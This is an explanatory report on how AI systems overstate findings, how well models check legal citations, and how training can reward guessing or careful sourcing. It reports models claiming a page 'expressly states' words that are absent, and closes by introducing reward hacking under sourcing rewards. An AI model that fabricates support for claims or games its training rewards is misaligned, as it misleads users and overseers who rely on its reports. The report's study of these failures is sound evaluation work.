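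Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, whether each treatment would benefit patients. In the earlier research, spin had raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points, and it raised every model's ratings by more. The models also carried the spin into plain-language summaries. When three models rated these summaries for benefit, those based on spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin with 97% accuracy when asked to look for it, but spin still affected its ratings more than the human experts' ratings. These models are also old, but the result shows that a model that can spot an overstatement won't necessarily correct for it.

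**Compressing sources that disagree.** A report that condenses 40 documents into a few conclusions must leave out a lot, and may drop the disagreements first. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that asking which of two methods is more promising seemed to make systems choose a side and drop the qualifications. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures whether answers acknowledge conflicting sources, found that prompting models to be balanced helped only a little.

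There is only weak evidence that having more sources causes smoothing. Systems that cited more documents tended to have worse smoothing scores, but largely because Gemini Deep Research cited the most and scored worst. Within a single system, reports with more sources were barely more smoothed than those with fewer. Conflicting sources can't be the whole explanation either, since the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested overgeneralised even when summarising a single abstract.

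Training may also contribute, since the people who rate models' answers may prefer confident ones. Partial reading has the best support of these causes, because Singha Roy and colleagues changed what the systems could read and measured the result.

### When readers want a general answer

Most people read about a medical trial to learn what it means for them, and a summary that never went beyond the 412 people in the invented trial would not tell them. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that generalising is an essential part of science when the evidence justifies it, and that generics can make complex findings easier to understand.

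The objection weakens their figures more than it weakens SmoothScore. In the coffee example, their method counts the change from "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" whether or not it would mislead anyone. SmoothScore gives a claim a score of 1 if the details it omits would not change the message, so a system can shorten and generalise without penalty as long as the evidence supports the result.

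Readers may also want less sweeping claims than the objection assumes. In the generics study, Peters and colleagues asked participants how best to report a significant finding of medium size. Of those who answered, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. Some participants thought "might" was too vague to be informative, so a summary that hedged everything would not satisfy them either.

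Uwe Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful, until you realize it's changed the meaning". A model can generalise without changing the meaning if it separates the study's result from its own inference. Suppose a 71-year-old asks whether a new blood pressure tablet would work for her. The model could reply that the tablet lowered blood pressure over twelve weeks in people aged 50 to 70, and that it would probably work for her too, although the trial included nobody over 70.

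## Checking whether a source supports a claim

Full documents and specific instructions reduce overstatement in AI research reports, but someone still has to find the overstated claims that remain. Lawyers call this work citechecking, which includes checking both the form of a citation and whether the source supports the sentence it is cited for.

Suppose an AI tool drafts the sentence below for a brief. Page 12 of the opinion contains both the ruling on Ms Dunn's email address and the judge's remark about text messages.

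> An email to a closed address is not notice, but a text message is. *Dunn v. Larkfield Storage*, at 12.

The first half of the sentence contains a breadth error, because the court ruled only on an address that the company knew was closed. The second half contains a status error, because the judge only suggested that a text message would probably have been enough. A hurried reader could miss these errors, because page 12 covers the same subjects in similar words. A check that catches both errors has seven steps.

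| Step | Result for the sentence about *Dunn* | What can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the claim | Two claims share one citation | A model, if a person looks over the result |
| 2. Confirm that the source exists | The name and reference match a case in the database | A database lookup |
| 3. Find the cited passage | Page 12 covers both subjects | A text search for quotations, a model for paraphrases |
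| 4. Confirm who is speaking | The judge, in the court's own opinion | A model in most cases, with a person to confirm |
| 5. Ask whether the court decided the point or only mentioned it | Decided for the email, only mentioned for text messages | A person |
| 6. Compare the breadth | The draft leaves out what the company knew | A model can raise doubts, but a person has to settle them |
| 7. Look for later reversal | No later court has rejected the ruling | A citator finds the later cases, and a person reads them |

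Checking in this order saves work. If the case does not exist, there is no page to read, and if the words come from a dissent, it hardly matters how broad they are. The same steps work for a research paper.

### Isolating the claim and confirming the source

*Dunn* is easy to split because the word "but" separates the two claims. Longer sentences are harder to split. *L-MARS* (2025) describes a legal research system that instructs a model to break an answer into single assertions that can be checked independently, then compare each one with only the source cited for it. If the source supports just part of an assertion, the model marks the assertion "partially supported". The model is also told not to excuse an invented link between an assertion and its source because other evidence it has found supports the assertion, since an assertion can be true even when the cited source doesn't support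 it.

Models sometimes make mistakes when splitting sentences into claims. In a pilot, Verma asked a model to change a legal passage slightly so that one marked citation no longer supported it. The model often changed words that belonged to a different citation. A person should therefore review the list of claims before anyone checks them.

For the second step, a database is more reliable than a model's memory. Liu and colleagues used LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts, to measure how well AI systems find this and other errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and put errors into half of them. The other 300 texts are statements of holdings that older AI models wrote. The researchers checked these by hand and found 258 false.

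Five models had access to legal databases and the web, and each could take up to 30 steps per text. The table shows the share of each kind of error that the strongest and weakest models found.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invented a reference | 100% | 58% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 100% | 49% |
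| Wrong page | Changed the number to an earlier page of the same opinion | 53% | 19% |
| Altered quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95% | 31% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered the holding, or used a false one from an older model | 83% | 46% |

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, up from 58.2% without the search tools. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct and is low if either is low, was 55.0%. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8. It found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct, so its F1 score was higher, at 68.8%.

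Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can expose the first two kinds of error, but checking for the other three requires the text of the opinion. A failed lookup is a reason to search again, but it does not prove that the case is invented, because the database may have gaps. The test texts contained 132 genuine citations that the free database CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 used other sources to confirm 40 of those it did not flag, for instance by finding another opinion that cited the same case.

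The checkers also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief quoted a court as writing "jurisdiction over all" where the opinion has "jurisdiction of all".

### The right case but the wrong page

A checker that has found the case still has to read the cited page. Verma tested this by altering genuine citations from court opinions and briefs in three ways:

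- **An unrelated case.** The new citation points to a case from a different document, usually on a different subject.
- **A related case.** The new citation points to another case that the same document cites.
- **A wrong page.** The case stays the same and only the page number changes.

Verma gave each model the passage, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation had no page number. The model had to say whether the source supported the claim and explain why. The study covered thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of which ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of fourteen configurations. The table gives the lowest and highest recall, which is the share of altered citations that a model flagged.

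| Alteration | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Related case | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

One of GPT-5's mistakes shows how a model can fail to notice that a citation gives the wrong page. A court had quoted the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cited page 364 of a case about casino bonds. Verma changed the page number to 371, where the case describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a sentence that does not appear on page 371.

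In about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation included a phrase such as "expressly states" or "explicitly says" about something the page does not state. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it. Many of the passages containing these citations quoted the cited case, and in 92% of those the quoted words were nowhere on the page. An ordinary text search that allowed for brackets and ellipses would have caught nearly all of them. It makes sense to run that search first and use a model only for the paraphrases.

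Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, raised GPT-5.4's recall for wrong pages from 49% to 60% on court opinions and from 64% to 82% on briefs. The false positive rate, the share of genuine citations the model wrongly flagged, fell slightly on both.

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, instructing the models to look for any quoted words on the page, to judge the page instead of the case as a whole, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless the words were there. Every model caught more wrong pages. Recall rose by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions and by 7 to 36 on briefs, and GPT-5 improved even on passages without quotations. But the models also flagged more genuine citations. The false positive rate rose by 1 to 25 points, including a rise from 12% to 36% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on court opinions.

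Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical without making them more selective. Claude Opus 4.6 looks like an exception, because its recall on court opinions rose from 37% to 52% while its false positive rate rose only from 4% to 5%.

Some altered citations may still support their claims, because courts often return to a point several pages later and a changed page number can land on another supporting passage. Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected answers. They agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct answers, but 23 citations per collection are too few to estimate how many.

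**A changed page number is not a typical AI error.** In the brief for John Farris, the lawyer's AI draft gave the right result in *United States v. Anthony* but invented the reason for it. Citing the wrong page of a case that supports the claim is a much smaller fault. Verma's test is still useful because it measures whether a model reads the page it is given. A model that doesn't notice that a page is about casino competition may well miss an invented reason too.

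Verma also tested a subtler substitution, replacing the cited case with one that the original opinion had distinguished or criticised. The test was small, with 33 to 37 citations of each kind. With the ordinary prompt, the models flagged between 68% and 100% of these errors, a higher rate than for wrong pages, although Verma suspects that such errors may be even harder to detect.

GPT-5 found about half of the wrong pages both in LePhantomCite and in Verma's court opinions, but the causes differ. Verma supplied the text of the page, so GPT-5 missed errors because it misread the text. In LePhantomCite, the models had to find the page themselves, and about 20% of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free databases often lack them. Better access to court opinions would help with missing text and page numbers,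 but not with misreading.

### Who is speaking

The words on a page can match a claim but come from someone other than the court. One of Verma's altered citations pointed to two pages of the dissent in *United States v. Seckinger* (1970). The brief or opinion had cited the case for the rule that courts read an ambiguous contract against the party who wrote it. GPT-5 accepted the new pages as support, although the dissent does not state that rule.

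*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in a Chinese legal research report written by an AI system. The report cited a real judgment about a family property agreement and stated that the court had treated one clause as a gift contract. In fact, one of the parties had made this argument and the court had rejected it. The judgment does contain the phrase "gift contract dispute", but only as the name for the type of case.

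Demir and Canbaz found in *When Citations Mislead?* that models can usually tell speakers apart when they have the full opinion. A single page is less reliable, because the heading that identifies a dissent may be several pages earlier. A checker should therefore receive the whole document, with the author of each part marked.

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a German project on decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court, treats identifying the speaker as a separate step. It instructs a model to pick out an interpretation of a statute only if the court itself puts it forward. That would exclude the argument about the gift contract but not a dictum, because a dictum is also the court's own statement.

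### Decided or only mentioned

None of the benchmarks described here labels dicta, so they can't show whether a model would flag the claim about text messages in the sentence about *Dunn*. Verma's test checks only whether the page supports the claim. The paper's glossary defines a holding as "the legal determination or rule for which a case is cited", which would include a dictum that a lawyer cites as a rule. LePhantomCite uses "holding" similarly, for any proposition that a brief cites a case to support. Li and colleagues work with Chinese law and acknowledge that common-law systems may need different criteria for the force of a precedent.

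For now, a person who knows what the parties were disputing needs to judge whether the court had to settle a point to reach its result, or at least relied on it. A model can help by setting out the issue, the material facts and the court's order.

Researchers could build the missing test from existing opinions. They could pair an accurate statement of a holding with an accurate statement of a dictum from the same opinion, and put "the court held that" before each. A good checker would accept the holding and reject the dictum. The test should start with statements that every definition classifies the same way, as the five tests do with the judge's remark about text messages. Disputed statements, such as the sentence in *Payne v. Tennessee*, would need a third label.

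### Comparing breadth

LePhantomCite contains a compact example of a breadth error. A brief had stated, about a case it cited:

> These rules cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge.

(Retaliatory discharge means firing an employee as a punishment, for example for reporting wrongdoing.) The researchers used a model to alter the sentence:

> Any private policies cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge under Kansas law.

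"These rules" refers to particular rules that the brief has already identified, while "any private policies" covers every policy of every private organisation, including ones the court never saw. The words "under Kansas law" make the new version look more careful, but they limit only where the claim applies, not which policies it covers. A checker who compares the two sentences word by word may notice the added limit and miss the lost one. It is safer to list the conditions in the source and check which ones the claim keeps.

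GPT-5's recall of 83% for misrepresented content may overstate how often it catches errors like this one. Most of the misrepresentations in LePhantomCite are false holdings that older models generated from little more than a case's reference. Many of those may be wrong about the subject of the case, which is easier to notice than an omitted condition.

Some claims become too broad when legal language is put into everyday words. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,294 plain-language claims about US Supreme Court decisions. It contrasts the plain claim "The Supreme Court banned school prayer" with the formal ruling that "state officials may not compose an official state prayer". The paper treats this mainly as a difference in style, but the plain version is also much broader. It could be read as forbidding a pupil to pray silently before an exam, which a rule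 about official prayers does not do.

A source may also be real and accurately described, yet fail to support the claim. Li and colleagues describe an AI report which claimed that the ordinary right to revoke a gift does not apply to gifts of property in divorce agreements, and cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law. That article lets a donor revoke a gift before handing over the property, with a few exceptions, such as notarised gifts. It does not mention divorce, and read alone it suggests the opposite.

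A model may miss such gaps because it fills them from memory, as some in *When Citations Mislead?* apparently did. A useful precaution is to make the checker copy out the words that support each part of the claim and search for those words in the source. Another is to have a second model look only for passages that limit the claim, as SmoothScore does.

### Three tests instead of one

Li and colleagues score each citation from 0 to 1 on three criteria: *existence* (whether the source is real), *fidelity* (whether the report describes it accurately) and *applicability* (whether it supports the claim). They multiply the three scores, so a citation that scores 0 on any criterion scores 0 overall. The judgment about the gift contract fails on fidelity, and Article 186 fails on applicability.

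The researchers used these tests to find out whether checking improves a draft. An AI system with access to legal search tools wrote 72 research reports. A model then revised them in two ways, using either only information about which sources did not exist or the results of all three tests.

| | Average citation score | Court cases cited | Average applicability score of those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
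| Original reports | 0.74 | 146 | 0.83 |
| Revised for existence only | 0.81 | 104 | 0.76 |
| Revised using all three tests | 0.89 | 74 | 0.95 |

Removing invented sources raised the overall score, but the remaining court cases fit their claims less well on average than the original set had. A lawyer who only looks cases up in a database could be left with a brief in which every case is real but many are irrelevant.

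The gain from all three tests is partly a product of the design, because the same kind of check supplied both the feedback and the final score. The revised reports also cited only half as many cases. That is an improvement if the missing cases were bad ones, but the reports' score for legal evidence also fell, from 0.49 to 0.42. The scores seem fairly reliable, since an expert who reviewed 837 of the automatic check's judgments gave the same label about 90% of the time.

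### Later reversal

A claim can pass the first six steps and still be out of date. CaseFacts labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "overruled", using "overruled" for claims that rest on a decision the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

To find overruled claims, Putta and colleagues searched for pairs of similar but contradictory claims from different cases. A model compared the dates and judged whether the later case had overruled the earlier one. The researchers then kept the pair only if the later decision had a suitable outcome, such as "reversed". This filter is weak, because a court that reverses the decision under appeal has not necessarily overruled any precedent. Human reviewers approved 74% of the overruled claims they checked, compared with about 90% of the others.

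The researchers also tested GPT-4o on 500 of the claims, with and without web search. It chose the right label for 60.0% of them without search and 57.4% with it. It was also slightly worse at naming the relevant cases when it could search. This is weak evidence against using web search, because it comes from one old model and the difference in labels amounts to 13 claims. The scoring also penalised the model for citing any case outside a fixed list of 3,299, and web searches sometimes returned such cases. A search restricted to a good legal database might well have helped.

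AI could also do some of the work of a citator. Demir and Canbaz gave four models the paragraphs in which a later opinion discusses an earlier one and asked how the later court had treated the earlier case. They used 239 pairs of cases from Paul Hellyer's study of commercial citators. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, getting 79% right, and GPT-5-mini did best with the detailed labels that citators use, getting 68% right.

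For comparison, a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 pairs. Gemini's overall score matters less to a lawyer than the nine cases it missed out of 30 in the most serious category, which covers precedents that a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated.

Models gave better results on a narrower question, whether one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes this first test for a free citator being built by the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener. The researchers used 149 overruled decisions and several hundred others. They gave each model the six sentences before and after a citation, and told it whether these came from the majority, a concurrence or a dissent.

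Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that both found more than 90% of the overruled decisions and had an F1 score above 80%. Only Mistral Large's flags were correct more than 80% of the time, so at least a fifth of Claude's were wrong. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But Supreme Court overrulings are the easiest kind of reversal to recognise, because the justices often announce them. Partial reversals remain a problem for models, as they do for commercial citators, so someone still has to read the later case.

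### How many flags are right

A checker's recall, the share of bad citations it flags, is a poor guide to how much to trust its warnings. Suppose five of a brief's 100 citations are bad, and a checker flags 60% of the bad citations and 13% of the good ones. Those are roughly the rates for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning when the error was a wrong page in a court opinion. The checker would flag three bad citations and about 12 good ones, so only about one in five of its warnings would be correct.

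- Of the 5 bad citations, it flags 5 × 0.60 = 3.
- Of the 95 good citations, it flags 95 × 0.13 ≈ 12.
- Of its 15 flags, 3 are right, or one in five.

Good citations outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so most of the flags are wrong even though the checker is far better than chance. The next table repeats this calculation for 1,000 citations, 50 of them bad, using other results from Verma's court opinions.

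| Checker | Bad citations flagged, out of 50 | Good citations flagged, out of 950 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 30 | 124 | 1 in 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning and the page-focused prompt | 37 | 185 | 1 in 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 39 | 1 in 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the page-focused prompt | 26 | 48 | 1 in 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the page-focused prompt | 41 | 610 | 1 in 16 |

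GPT-4o-mini finds the most errors, but only by flagging nearly two-thirds of everything it checks, so a lawyer would save little time by using it. The page-focused prompt is worth using with Claude Opus 4.6, which then finds eight more errors and raises nine more false alarms. With GPT-5.4, the prompt leads to seven more errors found but 61 more false alarms. Accepting a citation only when two models approve it can also catch more errors, but it produces more false alarms too.

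The result depends heavily on the assumption that five in 100 citations are bad. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error. At that rate, 60% of the flags from GPT-5.4 with reasoning would be right, instead of 20%. A checker's precision will therefore usually be higher on a benchmark full of planted errors than on a careful lawyer's brief. The calculation also assumes that every bad citation is to a wrong page. Invented cases are much easier to catch, and nobody has measured how often checkers catch dicta presented as holdings.

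In the brief with 100 citations, someone who reads only the 15 that the checker flagged will find three of the five errors. That works well for an editor deciding where to start on a long article. But a lawyer who signs the brief is responsible for all 100 citations, including the two bad ones that the checker passed.

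## Training models to limit claims and to decline

A checker can catch a bad citation only after a model has written it. Developers could also train models to write fewer bad citations by rewarding answers that stay within their sources and state when no source fits, but most of the tests developers use reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure of an answer should still write it down, because that guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, found that nine of the ten widely used AI benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but it may give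 less than it would for a fair answer that contains an invented detail.

A model that always guesses will score higher on benchmarks than an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it does not know, and developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods. Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing useful.

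Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for mistakes and saying so in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold, t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is:

*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)*

This is zero when p equals t, and it rises as p rises. Answering therefore beats declining only when the model's chance of being right is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which does not match its own formula.)

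- A model that is 90% likely to be right scores 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 on average, so it should answer.
- A model that is 75% likely to be right scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for declining.
- A model that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60, so it should decline.

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool for a case holding that a letter posted to an empty house is not notice. The closest case the tool finds is Ms Dunn's, and there is a 60% chance that an examiner would accept it. Under ordinary grading the tool should cite the case, but if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, it should say that it found no case about letters.

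Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers conflict. With GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. It also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When each question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty level, including no penalty.

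However, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. The threshold rule works only for a model that can estimate how likely it is to be right.

This scheme treats each answer as right, wrong or declined, but someone who summarises a case can also make a narrower claim. Suppose graders find broad statements of a holding more useful, so they give 2 points for a correct broad statement and 1 for a correct narrow one. The broad statement has a 60% chance of being right and the narrow one 95%. Without a penalty, the broad statement averages 1.2 points and the narrow one 0.95. If a mistake loses 3 points, the broad statement averages 0 and the narrow one 0.80. A penalty can therefore discourage overly broad statements as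 well as guesses, provided the grader can recognise them.

### Turning parentheticals into exam questions

Training a model to describe holdings takes thousands of examples with known answers, and paying lawyers to write them is expensive. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) used a cheaper source in *When Does Pretraining Help?*. They built CaseHOLD, a dataset of 53,137 multiple-choice questions, from parentheticals that judges had already written.

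Each question comes from a citation in an American opinion followed by a parenthetical that begins with "holding". The text before the parenthetical is the question, and the parenthetical is the right answer. The four wrong options are parentheticals from other citations. Software picks the ones worded most like the right answer, excluding any that are nearly identical to it. A law student answered 94% of a sample correctly.

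In one question, the passage discusses whether the unauthorised use of a restaurant's name had confused consumers, and then cites *CommScope*. The right option is that a company had a valid claim because it plausibly alleged that a rival had deliberately registered a confusingly similar name. The wrong options concern other subjects, such as breach of contract. A reader can find the answer by matching the subjects, and has little else to go on because the question does not include the *CommScope* opinion.

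Every answer option in CaseHOLD begins with "holding", so the dataset tests whether a model can identify the holding a judge was citing, not whether it can tell a holding from a dictum. The answer key is also based on the citing judge's account of what the earlier court decided, so a model trained on these examples may learn the judges' mistakes too.

General-purpose models do fairly well on this test without special training. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested eight of them, and the best, GPT-4o, scored an F1 of 0.744 out of 1. Its score fell only to 0.728 when Arvin replaced the case names and citations with invented ones, which suggests that GPT-4o was not simply remembering the cases.

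### When the right holding is missing

CaseHOLD always lists the right answer among the options, but a lawyer looking for authority may not find any. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir added a sixth option stating that none of the listed holdings is the one the judge was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 test questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

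Demir compared six generative models, which write their answers as text, with four decision models. The company TypeSafe introduced decision models in September 2026 with a product called Jev. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. A user can then choose how cautious to be, for example by accepting a holding only if the probability of "none of these" is below 20%.

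The table shows all four decision models and three of the generative ones, including those with the lowest and highest error rates.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30% | 26% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 57% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 61% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 38% | 4% |
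| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 86% | 2% |

In one question, the passage cites *In re Bernal* on whether a court should create a new remedy. Demir had replaced the right holding with one about remedies sought too late. All six generative models chose the replacement, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none of these".

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also declined about one in four questions that had a right answer, so its few wrong picks do not show that it was best at recognising when the holding was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 62% of the questions with no right holding and wrongly declined 4% of the rest. When Demir adjusted pplx-decider's threshold so that it also wrongly declined 4%, it recognised 58%, and the other decision models did no better. The main advantages of decision models are their adjustable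 threshold and low price. On the original CaseHOLD questions, pplx-decider matched Gemini's accuracy (88%) at about one fifty-fifth of the cost.

A generative model can also state its confidence, but the number may be unreliable. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna rate its confidence in each answer. When no holding was correct and the model picked one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%. A rule to answer only when stated confidence was above 75% would not have prevented most of those mistakes.

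The generative models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no extended reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models. Replacing one holding with another is also only one way authority can be missing. A real case may be overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction or contain the point only as a dictum.

### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

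Demir then combined the two kinds of model. Under the agreement rule, software accepts a generative model's answer only if a decision model independently picks the same option, and sends everything else to a person.

To compare the rule with using one model alone, Demir gives each mistake a cost:

*cost = k × wrong citations + reviews*

Here, a "review" is an unnecessary one: the system declined or flagged a question even though the right holding was on the list. The number k is how many unnecessary reviews are as bad as one wrong citation. The next table shows the formula's results per 100 questions for Gemini 3.8 Flash, alone and with pplx-decider as the second model.

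| | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 18.4 + 3.0 = 21.4 | 92.0 + 3.0 = 95.0 |
| Agreement rule | 9.4 | 12.7 | 9.4 + 12.7 = 22.1 | 47.0 + 12.7 = 59.7 |

If a wrong citation and a review are equally bad, Gemini alone is slightly better than the agreement rule. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, the rule reduces the total harm by more than a third. The rule removes 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 reviews, so it is worthwhile whenever k, the number of times worse a wrong citation is than a review, is above about 1.08. Nobody has measured k for legal work, but a lawyer who faces a fine for a wrong citation and a few minutes' reading for a review would put it far higher.

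When the only doubt is whether one candidate holding is right, the formula gives the same threshold as an exam that deducts k points for a mistake. If the holding is right with probability p, the expected penalty is k × (1 − p) for citing it and p for sending it for review. The penalty for citing is lower when p is above k/(k + 1). With k at 5, a tool should cite a case only if the holding is more than 83% likely to be right.

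The share of correct outcomes barely changed under the rule, falling from 78.5% to 78.0%. But Demir counts a flag as correct when no listed holding fits, so the total doesn't show that the rule replaced some right citations with unnecessary flags and some wrong citations with justified ones. A lawyer would have to review both kinds of flag, which together come to more than 12.7 per 100 questions.

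Agreement between models is informative because they often fail on different questions. When all eight of Arvin's models chose the same option, they were right 92% of the time, but accuracy fell to 58% when they split between two options. The rule does not catch a mistake that both models share. Two generative models paired on the *Bernal* question would have agreed on the wrong holding.

### Teaching a small model to decline

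Law firms often cannot send clients' documents to an outside service, so Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, which a firm can run on its own computer. One version learned to imitate the probabilities that Jev gave for 10,000 questions, without seeing the right answers, and another learned from the right answers. Each version took about 90 minutes to train on a single graphics processor.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
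|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | 22% | 58% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 64% | 31% | 25% |
| Trained on right answers | 75% | 38% | 7% |

The untrained model picked fewer wrong holdings than Jev, but only because it chose "none of these" for most questions, whether or not a right answer was listed. A developer who measured only wrong picks would have concluded that training made the model worse.

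Both kinds of training improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The average gap between the two fell from 50 percentage points to between 2 and 3. The version trained on Jev's probabilities also learned to decline too often, as Jev does.

Training on right answers worked better than training to imitate Jev. By Demir's formula with k at 5, the untrained model incurs a penalty of about 123 per 100 questions, the version that imitated Jev 114, and the version trained on right answers 106. By default, the version trained on right answers picks more wrong holdings than the imitator, but it better distinguishes questions that have a right holding from those that don't. Given one of each, it assigns the higher probability of "none" to the question without a right holding 89% of the time, against 78% for the imitator. A firm could therefore raise its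 threshold to get a more cautious model that still declines fewer answerable questions than the imitator.

### Rewarding supported answers

A research report, unlike a multiple-choice test, has no answer key. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on longer work like this. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program can give points for citations that support the claims they are attached to.

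In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions that link several facts. One such question might ask where the architect of a certain museum was born, without naming the museum or the architect. Another model splits each question into single facts. A judge model credits a fact only if the agent's answer names the people or things involved, the cited pages fully support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts.

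An agent scores 0 points if its final answer is wrong and 0.7 if it is right, plus up to 0.3 for a right answer depending on how many facts it supported compared with the best attempt in the same group. The table shows the percentage of right answers on four tests for the larger of the two trained models.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for right answers only | Reward for right answers and support |
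|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA | 50.8 | 51.1 | 56.3 |

Rewarding only right answers made the agent slightly worse on two of the tests, while rewarding support improved its scores on all four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts, since an agent rewarded only for the final answer can check one clue, ignore the rest and guess. These scores show that rewarding support can help a model find right answers, but they do not measure how many of its citations support the claims they are attached to.

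*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 study, rewarded a model for the share of its factual claims that evidence supported, and this share rose by 24.7 percentage points. But when a judge compared the new answers with the original model's, it preferred the new ones only 43.5% of the time, because the model had learned to include true statements that were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance largely solved this. The share of supported claims still rose by 23.1 points, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time.

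Other researchers have had trouble repeating such gains. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods for training models to be factual, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then trained the same small model with each method and compared the results on four common tests. Apart from two results on long answers, no method did significantly better than the model without this training, and two methods lowered its accuracy by 18 and 25 points on a test of common misconceptions.

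This is a serious warning, but it is not conclusive. Amatya and colleagues lacked some of the original code and gave the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* only a tenth of its original training. Their common tests also used an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. They did not test Zhang and colleagues' method, and no comparable reproduction of it has appeared.

### How the rewards go wrong

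Training reinforces whatever behavior earns points, even if the developer did not intend to reward it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and rewards for careful sourcing can lead to several forms of it.

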